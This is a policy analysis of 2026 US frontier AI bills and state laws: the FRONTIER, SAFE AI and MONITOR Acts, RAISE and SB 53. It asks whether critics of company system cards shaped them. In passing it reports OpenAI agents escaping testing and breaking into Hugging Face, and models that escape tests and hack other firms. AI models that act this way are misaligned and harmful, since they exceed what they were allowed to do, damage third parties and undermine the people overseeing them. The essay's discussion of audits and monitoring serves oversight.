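The signatories complain that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies are keeping their own commitments. The second claim is largely right about unreleased models, which they had just mentioned, because system cards come out at release. It is exaggerated if it also covers released models, since the Midas Project had used two public documents to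 make a serious case that OpenAI had not kept a commitment.

The signatories also describe transparency as voluntary, although California had required reports since January. They could have made the better argument that even in a compulsory report, the company is judged by thresholds it wrote itself.

The letter does not mention system cards. The signatories cite "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. Encode, at least, knew the complaints about cards well, since its general counsel had publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The groups probably judged that senators would care more about a hack than about a disputed column in a safety framework. Neither the Midas Project nor PauseAI signed.

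Shortly before, two senators had made much the same point in a letter to congressional leaders. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, Axios, 15 September 2026) quotes Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal as writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They wanted a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Both had been at the 2024 hearing where Hawley asked whether OpenAI's claims about independent audits were accurate, so their doubts were not new. But they gave "rogue AI agent swarms" as the reason for urgency, and no link to critics of system cards has been shown.

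### New York and Illinois

The newer state laws mostly extend California's approach. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Ziosi and colleagues, who published a study of California's SB 53 in November, describe New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 as similar frameworks inspired by California's.

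That inspiration is enough to explain the form of both laws, so neither has a demonstrated link to critics of system cards. Any influence the critics had on SB 53 may have carried over to the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, was one of the five individuals who signed the September letter, which suggests he doesn't think laws like his are enough.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Governments can agree on such rules relatively easily because each company decides most of what goes into its framework, which is also the critics' main objection.

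### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the draft would have put the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which was receiving $15 million. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

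The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for AI safety anyone had proposed, but he concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

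On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part about the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, noted that only seven weeks had passed since the draft.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the July version of the bill. The bill uses the same threshold as California's SB 53, 10²⁶ computing operations, and also requires transparency reports and incident reports. It adds independent verifiers, licensed by the government, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a late report counted as a continuing violation, a 22-day delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro could bring fines of up to $22 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

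The bill also bases its heavier duties on how much a company has spent on AI over three years, while California uses annual revenue. A start-up that spends billions before it has many customers could face the bill's heavier duties but not California's.

Two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In the bill's announcement, copied on the website Capitol Releases, one supporter connected the bill to the incident. The incident may have helped the bill, but it can't have prompted it, because the June draft was already public.

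The bill draws mainly on state laws that it would make federal, which the FAQ lists. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Peters thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the draft. Readers of system cards may have been among them, but Peters didn't name anyone or say what they had asked for, so the grade is "no shown link".

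### The autumn proposals

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Also on 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

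Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the developer has to satisfy | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Trahan |
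| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | Two Democrats and one Republican |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the September signatories wanted. The government would test models both before companies used them internally and before release, which would cover agents like those that escaped from OpenAI. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people or companies. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which goes well beyond what critics of system cards asked for. The drafters also kept published safety frameworks and transparency requirements.

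Jacobs and Beyer had also sponsored H.R. 8094, the March bill that would have let companies disclose information about their models through a system card. At that time, they emphasised biased decisions and training data. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that AI companies "write their own rules" even as their models escape from tests and hack other firms, and Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings.

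No link has been shown between the Midas Project and Jacobs's complaint. The first half of the complaint could have come from the Midas Project, but campaigners had been saying the same thing about the whole industry for years, and she mentions no framework or card. The incidents are enough to explain the change between March and November.

Schiff explained his thinking in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He referred to rogue AI agents and a week of warnings from experts and executives, and praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Solender reported that several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had just gone public with their fears. So no link has been shown between the MONITOR Act and outside readings of system cards either.

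Lawmakers sometimes name the outside text behind a bill. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July. More than 1,300 people who work at the leading developers signed the statement, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A link between a bill and an outside reading of a system card would count as documented if it were this clear.

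The sponsors of the three larger bills could also have credited critics of system cards, but didn't. This is only weak evidence that the critics had no influence, because a statement signed by chief executives is more impressive to cite than a watchdog's analysis.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, though the government's emergency powers to halt models would start almost immediately. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control Congress by then, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

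### Who would do the testing?

Supporters of compulsory testing disagree about who should do it. This was the main dispute when Senate leaders negotiated their own bill in September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

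Others prefer private testers. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a group that supported the July FRONTIER Act, argued that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". That accountability is essential because, if developers could choose among competing verifiers, a lenient one might win more business, and the audit would resemble the self-assessment it was meant to replace.

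The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one set of proposals, makes a practical case for government testers. Only about five companies build the most advanced models, so the government might test them faster and more independently than a private testing industry that doesn't exist yet. But a requirement to pass a government test would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools, which would have to keep up with every major release.

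Audits also need methods that work, and some don't exist yet. An auditor examining GPT-5.3-Codex in February would have had no better established test of long-range autonomy than OpenAI did. The auditor could still have refused, before the release, to treat an inconclusive result as reassuring. That is an advantage over an outsider who reads the card afterwards, but only if the auditor has the authority to delay a launch.

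Some companies may face audits before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Should disclosure laws have more time?

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to learn what later laws should require. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is a compromise that makes companies reveal what they know while legislators decide what to do next. The researchers want California to settle practical questions first, such as how much detail a safety framework should contain and how officials should sort incident reports.

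They want fuller reporting of serious incidents, but they do not argue that disclosure is enough. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". After working on the study, some contributors took jobs that give them an interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives incident reports.

The argument for patience is reasonable, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and California has not yet brought a public case under it. But important evidence has already fallen outside the law. It did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that did most to change legislators' minds, and the public first heard about the break-in from the victim. A law meant to supply evidence for future rules needs to cover accidents during testing, or legislators will keep learning about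 them from victims and journalists.

### Cost and the fear of a patchwork

Other politicians think Congress risks doing too much. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". In a social media post that Solender quotes, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and warned that strong regulation could bankrupt the industry's leaders.

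Concern about different rules in each state is more widespread. Peters supported the July FRONTIER Act partly because he wanted uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". A developer releases the same model everywhere, so each new state law can mean another report and another definition of an incident. Developers already have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California.

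The usual remedy is a federal law that overrides the states, but that could leave the public with less protection if the federal rules are weaker. Bullock objected to the June draft for this reason, and the September signatories gave the same warning. A company that already meets the strictest state law would gain little from the change except lower standards. By December the sponsors of all three major bills had stopped trying to override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable political shift.

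Developers have also been trying to influence the federal rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier.

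### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI's global affairs team called for developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These rules would go beyond disclosure and cover the stage when OpenAI's agents escaped.

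Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could protect OpenAI from competition. Large companies can pay for the staff and technology, but newer ones might struggle. OpenAI made nearly the same point a year earlier, when it was resisting state rules. It wrote to Governor Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

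The suspicion is fair, but how much it matters depends on which companies the new rules would cover. If the legislature kept SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, most start-ups would be exempt, and the extra costs would fall mainly on OpenAI's largest rivals, which can afford them. Kimura worries that the rules would eventually reach smaller companies. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

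OpenAI also had a competitive reason to want the change. It said it had already accepted "great cost and delays to frontier research" to make its testing more secure. Competitors that didn't have to do the same could move faster unless a rule applied to everyone.
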